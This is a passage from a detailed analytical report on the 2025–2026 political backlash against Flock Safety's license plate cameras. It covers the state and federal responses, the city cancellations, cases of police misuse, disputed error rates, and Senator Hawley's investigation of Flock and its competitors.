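In October 2025 EFF published documents and court records that contradicted King and Flock. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus", logged evidence of the abortion and asked prosecutors about charging the woman. The Record reported that this investigation began two weeks after the abortion, which makes it hard to believe that deputies were urgently searching for someone bleeding to death. The family may still have been worried, and deputies may have had more than one reason for looking for her.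 But King was wrong to say she was never under investigation, and Flock had repeated the claim to the public as fact.

### The Illinois audit

The Texas search alarmed Alexi Giannoulias, the Democratic secretary of state of Illinois. In June 2025 his office began auditing data sharing at 12 local police agencies, according to the Illinois television station WAND. On 25 August he announced that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had gained access to Illinois cameras in violation of state law, and ordered Flock to end that access.

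Flock paused its pilot programs with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations nationwide. The company had previously insisted that it had no federal contracts, as the Institute for Justice pointed out in *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025). One police department said it did not know or understand that it was sharing data with CBP, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*.

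The audit did not settle what CBP was looking for. Giannoulias called the access a clear violation but did not say that the agency had sought immigration information, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* (2025). Flock's spokeswoman, Holly Beilin, suggested to the Illinois Times that CBP might have been investigating human trafficking. The audit covered only 12 of the hundreds of Illinois agencies that use Flock (Adams, 2025, *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*).

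The Chicago suburbs of Evanston and Oak Park ended their contracts, while Springfield, the Illinois capital, kept its cameras and said it did not share plate data with federal agencies.

### Wyden's letters

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, first tried to get Flock to prevent abuse of its cameras. On 25 July 2025 he announced that the company would filter searches of Oregon cameras, as it already did in four other states, to stop out-of-state police from using them for abortion or immigration cases. By 16 October he had given up on this approach. In a letter to Langley that day, Wyden (2025) called abuse of the cameras "inevitable" and advised communities to remove them.

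The filters checked the reason an officer typed for words that suggested abortion or immigration, so an officer who typed "investigation" got through. Wyden's staff looked at records of 11.4 million searches from a six-month period, which EFF had obtained through a records request. In more than 14 percent of the searches, or about 1.6 million, the officer had typed only "investigation" and no case number. An agency could make its own officers pick from a list of reasons but could not make outsiders do so when they searched its cameras. Until August, agencies could also choose a setting that let their officers search other agencies' data without giving a reason. Flock removed the setting shortly after Wyden's office asked about it.

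About 75 percent of Flock's police customers had joined its National Lookup Tool, which opens each member's cameras to all the others. Wyden said the figure was probably so high because Flock lets an agency search nationally only if it shares its own data, and because the company had assured customers that the Department of Homeland Security had no access. Flock admitted to his office that it had "inaccurately informed" them, and blamed "internal miscommunication". CBP ran only about 200 searches during the pilots and Homeland Security Investigations about 175, but a single national search can cover the whole network, which 404 Media reported had 80,000 cameras.

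Dan Haley, replying for Flock, welcomed the scrutiny but complained that critics were using the company's openness against it, according to Hansen-White (2025), a reporter at the Oregon public radio station KLCC. He argued that credible allegations of abuse across 6,000 communities were so few as to be statistically negligible. But allegations include only the abuse that someone has noticed and reported. Flock did not proactively audit its customers' searches, and its communications chief had told the press that it was not the company's job to "police the police". Wyden did not know how common abuse was either. His claim that the known cases were the tip of an iceberg was a guess, though a reasonable one, since an officer misusing the system has a strong incentive to enter a vague reason for the search.

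On 3 November Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, asked the FTC to investigate Flock's security. The company did not require multi-factor authentication, which asks for proof of identity beyond a password, so anyone with a stolen police password could search the network. Congressional staff had found stolen passwords for at least 35 customer accounts in a public database. A Drug Enforcement Administration officer had also run searches on the account of a detective in Palos Heights, Illinois, who said that members of his task force commonly used his login. The lawmakers argued that the FTC had treated the lack of multi-factor authentication as an unfair business practice in cases against four companies, including Uber. Flock had not responded when Biometric Update published *US lawmakers call for FTC probe into Flock Safety*.

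The most prominent officials who challenged Flock in 2025 were Democrats. Apart from the security letter, they were mainly worried about immigration and abortion.

### From college towns to the highway bill

The local campaigns had a similar slant at first. In February 2026, NPR counted at least 30 places that had switched off their Flock cameras or canceled contracts since the start of 2025. Its report, carried by Michigan Public (2026), named four liberal college towns, Flagstaff, Cambridge, Eugene and Santa Cruz, and described residents' fears that the cameras were helping President Trump's deportation campaign. There were exceptions in Texas, where officials in Hays County and San Marcos had asked for evidence that the cameras worked and received none, according to EFF's review of the 2025 cancellations.

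Around the same time, Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, dropped a planned integration with Flock after a backlash to Ring's Super Bowl advertisement. A Flock spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Flock had nothing to do with the ad and that the integration had proved too difficult with the resources available.

In May, Scott Perry, a conservative Republican from Pennsylvania, and Jesús "Chuy" García, a progressive Democrat from Illinois, proposed a one-sentence amendment to a $580 billion highway bill before a House committee. Under *Amendment Offered by Mr. Perry of Pennsylvania* (Perry, 2026), anyone receiving federal highway aid "may not use automated license plate readers for any purpose other than tolling".

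Nearly every government in the country takes federal highway money. In *Legislation Killed That Would Have Effectively Blocked Police LPR, Including Flock*, Smythe (2026) put the total at $53 billion to $57 billion a year and called the amendment "a political sledgehammer" because in practice it would have ended police plate reading nationwide. Congress has used highway money in the same way to set a national drinking age. Flock opposed the amendment and said it would take away tools first responders needed.

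More than 40 groups signed a letter supporting the amendment, published in Demand Progress' *Perry-García Amendment to Ban Flock Automatic License Plate Readers* (2026). They included the ACLU, EPIC and an order of Catholic missionary sisters, but also the Libertas Institute, a libertarian group in Utah, and Americans for Prosperity, which had fought Hawley's 2019 bill on political bias. The groups warned that the FBI was preparing to spend $36 million on nationwide access to plate readers, and noted that California's attorney general had sued the city of El Cajon over sharing plate data with hundreds of outside agencies.

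The committee reached the amendment at about 9:40 p.m. on 21 May. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250*, Perry cited 16 cases of misuse. Representative Mike Ezell, a Mississippi Republican, replied that the readers help police recover abducted children. Many other members said the cameras raised real problems but opposed the amendment, which lost by 18 votes to 44. Smythe reported that García said nothing to advance it during the session and that it died without substantive debate, though the latter claim conflicts with Eno's account. One of Flock's lobbyists used to be García's chief of staff, but García's office confirmed that he supported the measure, and his silence in a meeting that ran past midnight is weak evidence of Flock's influence.

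Demand Progress' *Rick Larsen Helps Sink Bipartisan Ban on Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026) accused the committee's senior Democrat, Rick Larsen, of putting Flock's profits ahead of Americans' privacy. A more ordinary explanation is that Larsen and the Republican chairman, Sam Graves, were protecting a bill that party leaders had already negotiated. They opposed all sorts of amendments that night. Perry offered about 20, including cuts to ferries and wildlife crossings, and then was one of only two members to vote against the whole bill. The 18 to 44 vote is therefore a poor measure of what the committee thought about plate readers, though it does show that many members who disliked the cameras would not vote for a near-total ban.

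### Conservatives join in August

By August 2026, news outlets had run a series of stories about officers accused of using Flock to track former partners, and well-known conservatives had begun to attack the company. One was Greg Steube, a Republican representative from Florida. Police in Sarasota, which is in his district, had fired an officer accused of looking up one plate more than 300 times. On 22 August, Steube posted that police who want to use Flock to catch criminals should "GET A WARRANT".

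Benzinga's *Rep. Greg Steube Calls For Flock Camera Ban* (2026) described Steube as demanding a ban, but he asked for less when he spoke to Fox News (2026). He compared the monitoring of drivers to *1984* and the Chinese Communist Party, but said he did not think anyone could stop the cameras from being used. He wanted "legal parameters" to protect Fourth Amendment rights, and threatened Sarasota's federal funding unless the city promised reasonable restrictions. Langley told the network that banning the cameras would be like banning vehicles, which the country had instead regulated with laws on drunk driving and seatbelts. Both men spoke of regulation rather than a ban, though Langley did not ask for warrants.

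Tucker Carlson, the former Fox host with one of the country's biggest podcasts, mocked Langley on his show, according to Gizmodo's *Republican Senator Launches Investigation Into Flock as Backlash Sweeps Country*. His ridicule probably reached more conservatives than any coalition letter. Others on the right defended the cameras. Rafael Mangual of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox that they were a net positive and that police do not give up their guns just because some officers misuse them.

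By then, almost everyone could find something to object to in the search logs. Catherine Crump, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by TechSpot (2026), pointed to the Texas abortion case and to reports that federal agents had used the cameras to identify people at a gun show.

In a Michigan congressional race, the Democrat William Lawrence called the cameras "the most un-American thing I can imagine". A spokesman for the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett, told PBS that Barrett was cosponsoring a bill to ban federal use of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Hawley's letter of 26 August as the highest level of backlash to date against Flock Safety, which had until recently faced mostly local opponents.

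### Tempe and Cave Creek

Two Arizona communities dropped Flock on the day of Hawley's letter. Tempe, where about 63 percent of voters back Democrats, switched off its cameras and said it would not look for another supplier. Three hours later, Cave Creek, a small, affluent and more Republican town north of Phoenix, ended its use of Flock.

Tempe's decision is the more surprising. The city told Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*, that the cameras had helped solve crimes and that its monthly audits had found no misuse, but Mayor Corey Woods said the risk of misuse was still too great. Cave Creek's officials mentioned abuses elsewhere and the theft of one of their cameras, but they objected mainly to the network. Outside agencies could search the town's records, and officials saw no way to guarantee residents' privacy once those agencies had the data.

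A town with that objection could keep its cameras and turn off the sharing. Tempe had cut off automatic sharing earlier in August but decided that this was not enough. Flock replied that cases would take longer to solve and that some missing children might not come home. Flock gave no estimate of how many, but Tempe agreed that it was giving up something useful.

### Abbott and DeSantis

The next evening, 27 August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered state agencies to stop funding Flock cameras. He acted as The Texas Tribune (2026) was about to publish an investigation of how the state had paid for them. In 2023 the legislature had added a $1 charge to car insurance policies to fight the theft of catalytic converters. A little-known state authority, whose board members are mostly Abbott appointees, then used at least $30 million of this money to help install at least 3,200 Flock cameras.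 Lawmakers of both parties said no one had mentioned cameras when they passed the law.

Abbott told the radio host Glenn Beck that Texas was reducing Flock cameras "dramatically". His spokesman said most of the money for them came from the federal government, according to The Texas Tribune. But the authority had helped to pay for about a quarter of the state's Flock cameras, based on the campaign group DeFlock's estimate that Texas has at least 13,000. Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent in the November election, accused him of paying for a surveillance state and then pretending "to pump the brakes right before an election", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Abbott pauses state funding as Texas cities ditch Flock cameras*.

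After the order, the state police stopped adding cameras but kept the ones they had, at least 940, and Abbott let cities decide about theirs. The Texas Tribune analyzed about 615,000 June searches of the state police cameras and found that 48 percent came from outside Texas. Officers had given immigration-related reasons for 111 of the searches and "traffic infractions" for more than 58,000. The logged reasons are unreliable, as Wyden's staff had found, but the controversial searches seem to be a tiny share of the total, and searches for very minor offenses a large one. More than 2,800 agencies had searched the cameras without signing the agreement that the state police said they required. After the newspaper asked about this, the state police said they would shut those agencies out.

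Ron DeSantis of Florida went further on 31 August, when his transportation department revoked every permit for plate readers on state highways and gave police 30 days to remove them. Five days earlier, he had called the cameras "out of control". DeSantis said that a drive to Buc-ee's, a chain of giant gas stations, was "none of the government's damn business". In Fox Business' *'None of the government's damn business'* (2026), he accepted that every sheriff in Florida could point to cases where the readers had worked, but he worried about where the data went. He suggested that companies could make a lot of money by selling it, though he cited no case of Flock doing so. Flock said it would support "thoughtful legislation" with privacy safeguards but not a ban.

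Florida's order did not cover cameras on private property or automatically remove those on city and county roads, according to NOTUS's *Florida Becomes First State to Remove Flock Cameras From State Roads*. It covered cameras from all suppliers. The sheriff of Levy County told residents that his readers were not Flock's, 352today reported. The outlet put the number of affected cameras at around 700. The James Madison Institute (2026), a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that the order was only a memo and that a later official could reverse it.

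### Who stopped, who switched and who stayed

Many cities that left Flock did not give up plate readers. Denver, where critics feared that immigration authorities could reach the city's data, moved to replace Flock with Axon, best known for Tasers and police body cameras. In Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026), the mayor's office and the police still said that plate readers made the city safer. Longmont, Colorado, also signed with a Flock competitor. The council in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, gave its police 120 days to find a supplier that offered more control over data, and the mayor said in the Mayors Innovation Project's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026) that the city was "not against the technology". Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that a "significant number" of agencies wanted to switch, according to WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police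 surveillance companies see an opening*.

Switching vendors makes sense for a city that objects to Flock's sharing rules or doubts its honesty, but it doesn't help residents who object to a record of every passing car. Protesters made that point outside Axon's headquarters in Scottsdale in August, and some officials agreed with them. Sheriff T.K. Waters went beyond the Florida order and ended all plate reading by his office throughout Duval County, according to the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office's *JSO Discontinues Use of License Plate Readers* (2026). The council in Englewood, Colorado, canceled its Flock contract and also turned down Axon's cameras.

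Counts of cancellations vary because groups count different things. The most useful count is from the Institute for Justice (2026), which excludes places that only paused their contracts or changed supplier. It lists 284 local governments that canceled or declined to renew a plate-reader contract between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. The list slightly overstates the total because it has two entries for the same decision in Newburgh, New York, and one for Milwaukee County that covers only the cameras in its parks. But each entry gives a date, a type of decision and usually a reason, so readers can check it.

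Secure Justice, an Oakland campaign group that counts only Flock contracts, has recorded 214 cancellations since 2021. Ninety of them came in August 2026, four times as many as in July. The governors caused some of the cancellations that followed. Panama City and Live Oak, Florida, canceled after the state's order, and El Paso announced that it would shut down its 150 cameras because state grants had paid for all of them. Others canceled for financial reasons, including Itasca County, Minnesota, where officials called the cameras "easy money to cut".

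Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products. The 284 amount to less than 6 percent of that number, and some of them had used other suppliers. Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, renewed in May for just under $869,000, and its sheriff's office has access to 480 cameras, according to Jones (2026), in *Harris County renews flock cameras amid concerns over potential privacy and misuse*. Dunwoody, Georgia, twice delayed its renewal over security and privacy concerns, then signed with added safeguards. Renewals rarely make the news, and no one seems to publish a national count of them.

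Flock told reporters that new city partnerships were outpacing nonrenewals in 2026 by about ten to one. That ratio is hard to reconcile with other figures. Secure Justice had counted 165 cancellations in 2026 by late August, and ten times that would be 1,650 new cities in eight months, about a third of all the communities Flock says it serves. Yet Flock's public total has been "more than 5,000" since at least May 2025. The discrepancy may arise because "nonrenewals" excludes contracts that cities ended early, which make up most of the recent entries in the Institute for Justice's list. Flock did not say how many customers it had gained.

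The cancellations may matter more than their number suggests, because police pay for access to other agencies' cameras as well as their own. Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, expects each departure to make the network less useful to the agencies that remain. That has happened in at least one city. In October, Richmond's mayor said the city would let its contract lapse in July 2027 and that the cameras were "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them.

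## The investigation of Flock and its competitors, August and September 2026

Hawley's letter of 26 August to Garrett Langley listed recent scandals, made a short constitutional argument and demanded records. He reused most of it in an op-ed two days later and in letters to three of Flock's competitors the following week, so his argument rests largely on the same few cases. He described the cases of police misuse accurately, though one was worse than he said. He was less careful about the cameras' errors, and the false alerts he cited from Los Angeles came from a different company's system.

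### The letter to Flock

Hawley made a brief constitutional argument in the letter his office published. He wrote that Americans do not give up their privacy when they drive to work or to church, and that the Supreme Court treats a full record of someone's past movements differently from an ordinary sighting in public. That is the reasoning of *Carpenter*, the only case he cited in the version he later sent to Axon. The newer ruling in *Chatrie*, which set no minimum on how much location data counts as a search, would have helped him more.

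Hawley is right that Congress never authorized the network, but cities do not need its permission to put up cameras. His complaint therefore supports passing a new law but does not suggest that Flock has broken an existing one. He also overstated the problem when he wrote that Flock's internal policies are "in practice, the only safeguards" for hundreds of millions of people. Illinois bans the use of plate data for immigration enforcement, California has required police to publish a plate-reader policy since 2015, and Wisconsin prosecutors convicted the Milwaukee officer in Hawley's own example. Such laws can still fail, as the Illinois audit had shown.

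Hawley suspected that Flock might be selling data, but he did not cite any sale. He wrote that the company's $8.3 billion valuation puts it under enormous pressure to find new commercial uses for what it collects.

Hawley did not mention immigration or abortion, although searches of those kinds were behind most of the Democrats' complaints in 2025. He could have cited a recent case from Dayton, Ohio. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers*, officials there covered all 72 of the city's Flock cameras with black trash bags in June 2026 after police found more than 7,000 immigration-related searches by outsiders. Hawley wrote instead about people stalked by an officer or wrongly suspected by police. This probably made the letter easier for other Republicans to support, and Democrats had no reason to object to it.

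Langley had 13 days to produce the documents. According to Axios' *Senate Republican investigates Flock cameras*, Hawley wanted a list of all known or suspected misuse since 2021, the company's policies on police access and camera placement, and its files on accuracy, security and any data it collects besides plates. He also asked about its contracts with local governments, its revenue and its investors. Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel said the company would respond directly to Hawley's questions and looked forward to working with the subcommittee. Hawley would need the subcommittee's Democratic leadership to agree to a subpoena, and Axios thought they might well do so.

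### The writs of assistance

Hawley (2026) compared the camera network to the colonial writs of assistance in *Why I Am Investigating Flock*, an op-ed published on 28 August by the conservative news site The Daily Wire. The writs gave British customs officers almost unlimited authority to search anywhere for smuggled goods. The Boston lawyer James Otis challenged them in court in 1761 and lost, but John Adams later said that American independence was born there. Hawley stressed that Otis objected to open-ended power without limiting rules, not to law enforcement or searches in general.

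The comparison works in one respect, which is that a Flock user, like a customs officer with a writ, can decide alone whom to look for, without persuading a judge. But customs officers used the writs to enter homes and warehouses, while Flock's cameras photograph cars on public roads, and judges who rule for the police rely heavily on that difference. The comparison also supports a warrant requirement, since the Fourth Amendment addressed open-ended searches with warrants that name what police may search. Hawley did not call for warrants in the op-ed. He asked for "reasonable safeguards" in a law that would apply to every company.

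He was more cautious here than in the letter. He admitted he did not know whether Flock had broken the law and called the Fourth Amendment limits "unsettled questions". He raised a new worry about reports that Flock used gig workers in the Philippines to classify what its cameras record. He wrote that Congress should not take Flock's word for it, even if the company promised to fix everything. He had taken the same view of online tracking in 2019. He ended by saying that the people, rather than venture capital funds, AI executives and big tech companies, should set the rules through law.

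### Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada

Hawley wrote to the three competitors on 2 September and gave them until 16 September to respond. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026) announced the letters the next day. Motorola Solutions, best known for police radios, bought the plate-reader company Vigilant Solutions in 2019, and Verkada sells security cameras that store video in the cloud. An investigation of Flock alone would have missed the many cities that kept plate readers but changed supplier.

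Hawley's letters contained little specific to each of the three companies. All the cases of misuse and error he described involved Flock. He also warned all three companies about "little-known corporations", although Motorola is well known.

In the version of the annex for Axon, Hawley (2026) asked ten written questions and made twelve requests for documents, going back to January 2021. He asked whether a search goes ahead if the user leaves the reason blank or types something generic such as "investigation". He also asked how often the system identifies a vehicle completely and correctly, and how often its alerts are wrong. Other questions were about tracking people by their faces or bodies, and about links to data brokers or to data stolen in security breaches. He requested price lists, lobbying expenses, the names of large investors, and records of any help the company gave police in winning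 grants.

The third question may be the most useful. Each company was to give the number of confirmed cases of misuse for every year since 2021 and say whether the company, the customer or an outsider had discovered each one. Full answers would give Congress a much better measure of misuse than a count of news stories.

Hawley's own examples came from news stories. His footnotes cite a public radio report for the Missouri case and one Reason article of 13 August for Milwaukee and both California cases.

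### St. Charles County and Milwaukee

On 20 August the police in St. Charles County, outside St. Louis, announced they were ending their use of Flock because a civilian employee had abused it. KCUR's *A Missouri police department axes Flock cameras after staffer's 'egregious misuse'* (2026) reports that Flock representatives had told the police chief, Kurt Frisz, about a tool that scans for suspicious search patterns. Two days later he learned of an abnormal pattern in one employee's searches. The employee admitted searching for personal reasons and resigned after receiving a notice of termination. The check went back to 1 January and found no other suspicious pattern.

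Hawley told the story correctly and called it evidence of a "woeful lack of safeguards", but it is better evidence that a safeguard existed and the police chief had not known about it. Frisz did complain that the tool gave no easy access to a complete search history. He dropped Flock, and black bags now cover its 28 cameras in the county. Hawley did not mention that Frisz's department still uses plate readers from another vendor, which Frisz considers better.

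The safeguards did fail in Milwaukee. *Milwaukee officer charged in flock camera misuse* (Luthern and Clarey, 2026) describes the criminal complaint against Josue Ayala, who joined the police in 2017. Between 26 March and 26 May 2025, he looked up the plate of the person he was dating 124 times and the plate of that person's ex 55 times, nearly three searches a day in total. Madison365's *Milwaukee police officer charged with using Flock cameras* gives the same count for each victim, as did Hawley.

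Ayala typed "investigation" as his reason for every search. Wyden's staff had often found the same one-word reason in the logs, so it would not have stood out. Ayala's department apparently noticed nothing until December, when the ex entered his own plate on HaveIBeenFlocked.com, which publishes search logs that police agencies have released under open-records laws. He saw Ayala's searches and filed a complaint.

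Hawley was right that a private citizen, not Flock's audit systems, had caught the officer. But he wrote that prosecutors had charged an officer who "allegedly" made the searches, when Ayala had already pleaded guilty in June. On 15 July a judge gave him a year's probation and a $500 fine, according to FOX6 News Milwaukee's *Flock search misuse* (2026). The maximum was nine months in jail and a $10,000 fine.

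Hawley also missed that Flock has since started to redact its network logs, which would have strengthened his case. The logs no longer show which officers are searching or what they are looking for. Kilmer (2026), in *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner*, points out that the same searches would stay hidden today. Flock removed the check that exposed the Milwaukee searches and left oversight to the police department that had missed them.

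The department has since tightened its rules. Everyone with access had to reapply, and most officers lost it, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. Jannene of Urban Milwaukee reports that, besides Ayala, prosecutors charged Tehrangi Chapman, an internal affairs detective, over 20 searches for two people. By 28 August the department had investigated three officers and was publicly defending the cameras, according to Calvi's *Milwaukee police defend Flock cameras amid misuse investigations* (2026).

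### How common is misuse?

In August 2026 The Washington Post reported nearly 50 cases in which police officers were charged with or accused of using the cameras for unauthorized purposes. Many had tracked current or former partners or family members, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026). 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* counted more than a dozen stalking cases. In one, an officer in Orange City, Florida, looked up his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times in 2024 and her parents' plates at least 39 times. The Cato Institute's *Dems and Republicans Unite Behind a Common Enemy* reports that a Virginia deputy allegedly used plate readers to track a woman 1,639 times in several months.

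It would be more useful to compare the fifty cases with the number of people who have logins, and with how many of them have had their searches checked, than with the number of agencies. The total is small relative to the thousands of agencies that use the system, as Flock argued in 2025, but agencies are the wrong denominator. Known cases were often discovered by luck, such as when a victim found the right website or a colleague noticed something odd.

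Departments that audit their systems have had mixed results. Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees in August, four of them officers, after Flock's audit function alerted it to misuse. Chandler, Arizona, audited its system routinely for three years before it found any use it could not explain, and then gave up its 40 cameras, according to the City of Chandler's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock's Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). Those three years suggest that misuse may be uncommon where officers know they are being audited. However, departments rarely make the news when their audits find nothing, and some departments never audit at all, so they have no findings to report.

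Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen "curiosity searches" because officers had misused other databases, including the FBI's, before Flock existed. A plate reader is more useful to a stalker than most of those databases because it shows where someone has been.

### Roseville's 71 percent

The California department with the wrong alerts was in Roseville, near Sacramento. Police there reviewed 1,427 Flock alerts from 2023 and 2024 and blamed 71 percent of them, about 1,000, on misread plates, according to Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026). The alerts flagged vehicles as stolen or used in a felony, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong*. In one case the software repeatedly read a 9 as an 8 and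 mistook an innocent driver's car for a stolen one.

So the fault here was in how the software read the plates. The 71 percent is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read. Suppose that cameras photograph a million cars, ten of them stolen. The software recognizes all ten, but it also misreads 25 other plates as plates on the hot list. It has wrongly flagged only one car in 40,000, yet 25 of its 35 alerts, or 71 percent, are false. Stolen cars are so rare that even a fairly accurate reader can produce mostly false alerts. An officer deciding whether to stop a car still needs to know the share of alerts that are false, because it shows how far to trust an alert.

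Some false alerts result from a deliberate design choice. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes an explanation that Flock's system flags partial matches at the request of police, because they sometimes have only a few characters of a plate and would rather check a wrong car than miss the right one.

Flock does not deny that Roseville had problems, but says the installation was unusual. The city had asked for rear-facing cameras, mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company normally recommends, and was using older hardware. That may explain part of the 71 percent error rate, but it can hardly explain the gap between that rate and Flock's claim of fewer than nine human-reported errors per million alerts. At Roseville's rate, a million alerts would include about 710,000 errors. Most officers who see that an alert is wrong probably never report it,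 in which case Flock's figure is a poor measure of accuracy.

Hawley quoted the 71 percent figure correctly but did not mention the outcome of the wrong alerts. The city says none led to a stop or an arrest, because officers must check the plate before they act. Roseville still uses the cameras.

Officers elsewhere have sometimes been less careful. The Institute for Justice (2026) keeps a list of errors, with links to the original reports. In July 2026, police in Richmond, Virginia, had a woman's car towed after an erroneous Flock hit placed it near a recent shooting. Police in Auburn, Washington, arrested the wrong man after using the cameras to search for a shooting suspect. Hawley cited the wrongful arrest of a Florida woman, who spent 13 days in jail after investigators searched Flock for a vehicle description.

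### The 161 alerts in Los Angeles

Hawley wrote that the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) had dropped Flock after an audit showed that officers stopped 161 vehicles "incorrectly flagged as stolen" in two months. The number comes from the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), which covers August and September 2025. The LAPD used plate readers from Flock, Motorola and Axon, but the inspector general studied alerts from Axon's cameras because only Axon's application recorded what officers did after an alert. Axon's cameras are in about 1,500 police cars, while Flock's 138 cameras in Los Angeles were all on poles.

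Officers confirmed that the cameras had matched all 161 plates correctly, but further investigation showed that the cars were not stolen. The most likely cause is an out-of-date hot list. A stolen car's plate stays in California's state database until the agency that entered it removes it. If the agency is slow, owners who have recovered their cars can still set off an alert. The inspector general gave this kind of delay as an example, but did not break down the 161 matches by cause.

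He also did not report that officers had stopped all 161 vehicles. An officer can select "Not stolen" in Axon's application after an alert, and might do so after a stop or after checking the records. Some of the drivers may have been very frightened. Of the 68 stops that ended in arrests, 46 were "high-risk" stops, in which officers typically draw their weapons and order people out of the car.

No one can calculate a reliable error rate from the available data. The system produced 50,183 alerts for 5,911 different plates, with many duplicates from several patrol cars passing the same vehicle. The 161 are less than 3 percent of those plates. Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* repeats a figure of 32 percent, which comes from comparing the 161 with the 337 stolen vehicles that police recovered. But the record shows no action for 4,575 alerts, so nobody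 knows how many of those cars were stolen. The inspector general's categories also add up to more than 5,911, and he warned that the data were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

Hawley probably got the story from the press. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* described the 161 vehicles under a headline about police stops. The Record's *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety* then reported, citing 404 Media, that Flock had wrongly identified them as stolen. Biometric Update was more careful in *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*, which attributed the alerts to the department's broader plate-reader program. Hawley's staff do not seem to have checked the audit. In a 2 September letter to Axon's chief executive, Hawley cited the 161 vehicles as an example of what was wrong with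 Flock, but the alerts had come from Axon's own system.

Langley blames false alerts on the FBI's national database of stolen vehicles, which he calls "archaic". The Los Angeles figures partly support him, since a perfect camera would have produced the same alerts. Hawley's annex did not mention hot lists or how quickly police remove recovered cars from them.

The LAPD also left for different reasons than Hawley implied. Its agreement with Flock expired in June, and in July its chief information officer said the department would not renew because of "serious concerns around civil liberties" and the data the cameras collect. Within a week the two sides were negotiating again, Rogelberg reported. The police wanted to own all the data and to stop Flock from sharing it or training AI on it. Six weeks later, Hawley wrote that the department had "dropped" Flock and did not mention the talks.

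Flock says that its customers own their data, but the LAPD's 2023 agreement let Flock keep rights to the recordings and use them for any purpose, according to the same audit by the Office of the Inspector General. A later agreement, for 50 cameras that Flock lent after the Palisades fire, made the police the owners but allowed the company to anonymize the data and use it to improve its products. Hawley had suggested that Flock might exploit drivers' data but pointed only to its valuation. The 2023 agreement is much better evidence, although it does not show that Flock ever sold the data.

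### Flock's changes and its defense

Flock had announced its shorter default retention period, case codes and limits by type of offense on 13 August, almost two weeks before Hawley's letter. He did not mention them. By 1 January 2027, the company will also require every police customer to use an audit tool that flags abnormal searches, according to Rankin and Lauer. The system will lock the user out until the agency completes an internal review. If an officer skips the case code in an emergency, the system will also flag the search for review.

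These changes would probably have caught Ayala. A tool that detects abnormal patterns should flag 124 searches for one plate, and he had no case number to enter, although an officer could enter the number of an unrelated case. The seven-day limit would have made little difference, since he was searching nearly three times a day. Departments would also still review their own officers' searches, and one of the accused in Milwaukee worked in internal affairs. None of the changes addresses misread plates or outdated hot lists.

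Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" because police officers would still decide whom to search for and when. He wanted judges to make those decisions. The ACLU said that shorter retention could be a step in the right direction but dismissed the rest as "retreads". Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who studies police surveillance, thought the changes were better than nothing but also wanted judicial checks on access. Chuck Wexler, who runs the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank, believed that privacy and effective policing could be balanced, but more likely through department policy than through changes by the company.

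Langley defends the cameras more broadly by saying that they do not recognize faces and that Flock's logs help departments identify officers who abuse the system. The Week's *Tools of surveillance* reports that he also finds it strange to trust the police with guns and Tasers but not with a camera that reads plates on a public road. A gun can do far more harm, but an officer who fires one normally has to explain why, while Ayala ran 179 searches and was not asked to explain them for months.

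### Do the cameras solve crimes?

Flock told Axios that its cameras have aided roughly a million police investigations and helped find around 10,000 missing people. Langley has made the stronger claim that the technology "solved" a million crimes in one year. CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* reported that the company's own methodology undercut this claim, and that Flock had made unsupported or inconsistent statistical claims before. Aiding an investigation is different from solving a crime, since detectives can run a plate search in a case they would have solved without it.

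Police departments' own figures are smaller and more believable. San Diego officers searched plate-reader data more than 140,000 times in 2024, and the data played a key role in 294 cases, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025). That is about one case for every 480 searches, though a single case may need many searches. The readers helped police arrest 208 suspects, recover 223 stolen vehicles, find a missing man with dementia, and catch a man wanted for trying to kidnap two children.

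San Diego had 35 homicides that year. The department says that the readers helped in a third of them, led to six arrests, and solved four cases that police would not otherwise have solved. The last figure is the most valuable because it estimates what would have happened without the cameras, but it is the judgment of a department that wants to keep the system.

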